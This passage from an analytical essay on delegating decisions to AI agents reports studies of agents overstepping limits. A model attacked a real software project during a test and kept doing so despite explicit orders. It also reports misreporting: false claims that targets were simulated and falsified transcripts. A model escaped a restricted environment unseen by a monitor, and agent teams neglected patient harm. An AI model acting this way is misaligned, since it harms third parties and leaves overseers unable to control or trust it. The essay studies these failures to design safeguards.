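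The agents also gave each other work. METR took a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI could not have sorted those assignments in advance, because its staff never made them. METR used AI agents for much of its analysis and warns that they are often unreliable, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), no real-world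 harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in a simulation where the model could not reach anyone. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also explicitly ordered it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. In a wider comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

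A careful employee would have inferred from the 16 facts that the attack was off limits, but those facts stopped none of the attacks, while one explicit order stopped 22 of 25. For anyone writing a policy, clear bans therefore seem to control agents much better than background information does. But three failures in 25 would be far too many for an action a company forbids, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An order in the user's own instructions might work better than one in a summary.

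These tests were unusual because the models worked with some of their safeguards switched off, on tasks that involved hacking. An insurer's claims agent will rarely face anything similar. Even so, Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of AISI's 43 runs. Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replays, although this may partly be because it more often suspected it was being tested.

Employees break rules as well, which is why employers back up instructions with locked doors, spending limits and second signatures. An organisation can do the same for an agent, and Järviniemi and colleagues want test environments that prevent harm even if a model attempts it. But the organisation then has to classify a task by what the agent's accounts and tools allow it to do, because a detailed manual that would make the task routine for a clerk doesn't make it routine for an agent that is able to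 ignore the manual.

### Consequences do not reach the agent

An employer can trust a messenger with large sums partly because the messenger could go to prison for stealing the money. An AI agent faces no similar punishment. A company can withdraw the agent's permissions or switch to another model, but it is far from clear that either prospect makes the agent more careful.

When several agents share a job, there is also a risk that none of them takes responsibility for it. Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when people who would step in if they were alone do nothing in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

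In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14.

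The researchers gave this job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis than the single agents' software did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With two less capable models, the gaps were only one and five points. But in a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An organisation therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one of its members.

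Agents in the sepsis teams tended to stay within their own assignments. They tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. Together these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, helped more with some models than with others. Combining a safety lead with a document in which the manager agent set out safety requirements for the whole system worked most reliably. The study used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

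The safety lead had no more to lose than the other agents, but it had a clear duty and the power to correct their work. *Oakwood* requires both that power and a risk of adverse consequences for accountability. The experiment suggests that the power is worth giving to an agent even without the risk. A person, such as the manager who decided to use the team, still has to bear the risk.

A safety lead cannot solve the other problem with the sepsis task, which is that the programming job included deciding how many deaths to accept in order to save money. That decision belongs to a hospital's management, but someone who sorted tasks by their titles would have given it to the agents.

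### Many small decisions can become a policy

Suppose an insurer receives 1,200 claims a year, each for $250, over power cuts caused by repair crews, and its policy can be read two ways. Forty human handlers would probably disagree. If half took the stricter reading, the insurer would refuse about 600 claims and pay the rest. Neighbours would get different answers, some would complain, and a manager would have to settle the question. If copies of one model handled every claim and took the stricter reading, the insurer would refuse all 1,200 and keep $300,000, and no customer could point to a neighbour who was paid.

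A threshold applied to each claim separately will miss this. On the earlier figures, a $3 review breaks even at $300, and each claim is below that. Each refusal is also permissible. But a manager who wanted to introduce a rule worth $300,000 a year would probably need approval.

Customers may lose money without the agent refusing any claims. Suppose it handles 30,000 food claims a year and starts asking every customer for a photograph of the spoiled food. If 5% of them have already thrown the food away and give up, 1,500 customers lose a total of $375,000. The insurer would record these claims as abandoned, not refused. A manager might have found the photograph requirement a reasonable safeguard against fraud, but no manager considered it.

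Consistency also has advantages. Customers with the same claim get the same answer, and if that answer is wrong, the insurer can change one instruction and reopen all 1,200 cases. Correcting forty handlers would take longer, and some might not remember why they refused claims.

The insurer can use these advantages only if it knows that the agent has made a choice. It could require the agent to record which reading of the policy it used, and limit the total value of the claims the agent may settle on a reading that no person has approved. With a limit of $10,000, the agent would have to stop after 40 repair-crew claims, and a person would decide which reading to use for the rest. The limit works only if the agent records the same reading under the same name each time. The insurer can also catch some mistakes by tracking how often customers are refused or give up, and asking why when either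 number changes.

### An agent's stated reasons are becoming weaker evidence

A reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation assumes that the reasons given are the ones that led to the decision. That assumption was never certain, and it is becoming harder to check. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had anticipated.

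According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve ones that would take about six. If an agent can do that much without written reasoning, a reviewer may find nothing in the record about the step that decided a case.

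AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

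An agent's written reasons can also mislead. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic found the same tendency in other incidents, where its models disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that they were on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a monitor may accept such reasons, and that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed one of these incidents as a result. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

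Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. The employee who approves an agent's decisions is in a weak position if the only explanation for them is the agent's own.

This affects some forms of review much more than others, and Caputo's approach most of all, because it depends on knowing an AI system's true reasons. Under Kupor's hiring memo, an official could still check an applicant's own documents even if the agent's reasoning were entirely hidden. A company can similarly check a payment against the bank's record instead of the agent's report. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays of what the agent did.

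### Sorting decisions as they arise

An organisation can respond to these problems by setting limits in advance and sorting decisions within them as they come up. The limits should start with permissions, because permissions depend least on the agent's cooperation. The "delegation envelope" of authorised actions is one way to write them down.

Many users of AI agents respond to failures by changing the agent's instructions, a weaker remedy than removing a permission. Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants how they would respond to each failure. Among people who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term change was to the agent's instructions, at 36% of the changes described. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions. The preference for changing instructions is understandable because it is quick, but the AISI replays suggest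 that it leaves a risk that removing the permission would eliminate.

The next safeguard is a set of points at which the agent has to stop and ask. Ordinary software should enforce them where possible, so that the agent doesn't decide whether they apply. For the company with the backlog of complaints, they might be:

- sending money to a new recipient
- deleting a record, or closing a complaint that the customer still considers open
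- starting another agent or asking for more access
- passing the $10,000 limit on claims settled under an unapproved reading

Suppose the agent handles 500 complaints a day and reaches one of these points 12 times. If each question takes a person ten minutes, all 12 take two hours. Reviewing all 500 complaints for three minutes each would take 25 hours, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that attention falls well before the end of such a queue.

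A short list of decisions reserved for people covers what software cannot easily detect. It could include choosing between two readings of a rule, making exceptions to policy, and trading off goals that cannot both be met. The item on trade-offs would have covered the sepsis task. The list should be explicit and short enough for staff to remember. Explicitness matters because the direct prohibition worked much better than the 16 facts.

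For everything else, someone or something has to classify each decision as it arises. The three questions in the American contractor rules, about alternatives, an acceptable range and oversight, work for this because they concern one decision at a time. The agent can answer them first, and a second model can check its answers and pass doubtful cases to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes similar monitoring, which triggers either automatic safeguards or human review.

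In the repair-crew case, the agent would find that the policy permits two readings and that the insurer has no guidance on which to use. It would stop, and a claims manager would choose a reading for all such claims. From then on the agent could apply the manager's rule, and unusual cases would still go to a person. The insurer would have a policy that someone had approved, after one decision instead of 1,200.

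Both lists will need updating. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. An organisation that uses agents can do this on a smaller scale, but it shouldn't rely on asking staff what has gone wrong. Only half of Mittal and colleagues' participants could describe a specific delegation failure without help, and between them they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read examples, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience.

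### Do agents know when to ask?

Fixed stopping points cover only the situations somebody foresaw. In other situations the agent has to recognise that it should ask, and the evidence on whether agents can do this is indirect and mostly discouraging.

Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask before a consequential step (276 reports) as about agents that asked unnecessarily (81). This may be partly because people are less likely to report needless questions, which participants in the follow-up study rated among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5.

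The AISI replays suggest that models can sometimes recognise a problem without acting on it. An organisation might be able to use this as a safeguard. Before a consequential action, its software could ask a separate copy of the model a direct question, such as whether the action would affect anyone outside the task, and block the action if the answer is yes. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this safeguard, and it would have clear limits, since Mythos 5 needed about four of the added pieces of information before it called the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not.

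Requiring an agent to report problems may not help if the agent never sees them. In one version of the sepsis experiment, programmer agents had to refer any safety concern to the manager agent, but this did not close the gap between teams and single agents. Agents in teams seldom tested the finished software, so they probably had few concerns to refer.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem using the "zone of indifference", a management theory term for the range of instructions that a worker carries out without thinking about them. Current models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When work passes through several agents, a small misunderstanding can travel down the chain without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can tell when a permitted request is too ambiguous to carry out, and that then challenge it or ask a person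 to verify it, but they don't report having built one.

None of these studies measures how often agents ask when they should, but an organisation can measure this for its own work. It can give the agent 50 claims in which the policy permits two readings, mixed with 50 clear ones, and count how often it stops to ask. Suppose it stops at 30 of the ambiguous claims and five of the clear ones. Ambiguity is rare in real claims. If 20 of 1,000 daily claims are ambiguous, the agent will ask about 12 of those and about 98 of the clear ones. Staff will get 110 questions a day, only about one in nine of which will need an answer, and they may soon start approving claims without reading the questions. Reducing the needless questions could matter as much as catching the eight ambiguous claims the agent settles without asking.

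### Which parts of the legal tests survive

Tests based on someone's work as a whole, such as the overtime rules' "primary duty" and *Oakwood*'s rule for part-time supervisors, are of little use for agents. An agent that copies 999 invoices and then deletes a supplier's account has done almost entirely clerical work, but the company needs to control the deletion.

The messenger exclusion still applies, but more narrowly. If the payment system accepts only the account number that the treasurer entered, an agent sending $2 million is like a messenger carrying a locked box. If the agent can enter any number, even precise instructions don't put it in the messenger's position. Meisburg's advice to look past job descriptions to a person's actual authority therefore applies to agents too, and even more strongly, because a company can read an agent's permissions directly from its systems.

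Tests that examine a single decision carry over best to autonomous agents. An organisation can ask whether a decision has one obvious answer, or whether it departs from a rule, without knowing who or what will make it. These tests also stay useful longer than asking whether a machine could do the work, which leaves fewer tasks for people with every new model. But someone has to apply them during the work as well as before it.

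German tax law uses risk flags, random checks and taxpayers' own requests to select which returns an official reviews. A company could use similar methods for its agents' work: a monitor, a random daily sample and a button that lets customers ask for a person. The random sample is especially valuable for autonomous agents because it can catch a decision that the company, the customer and the agent all failed to recognise as a decision.
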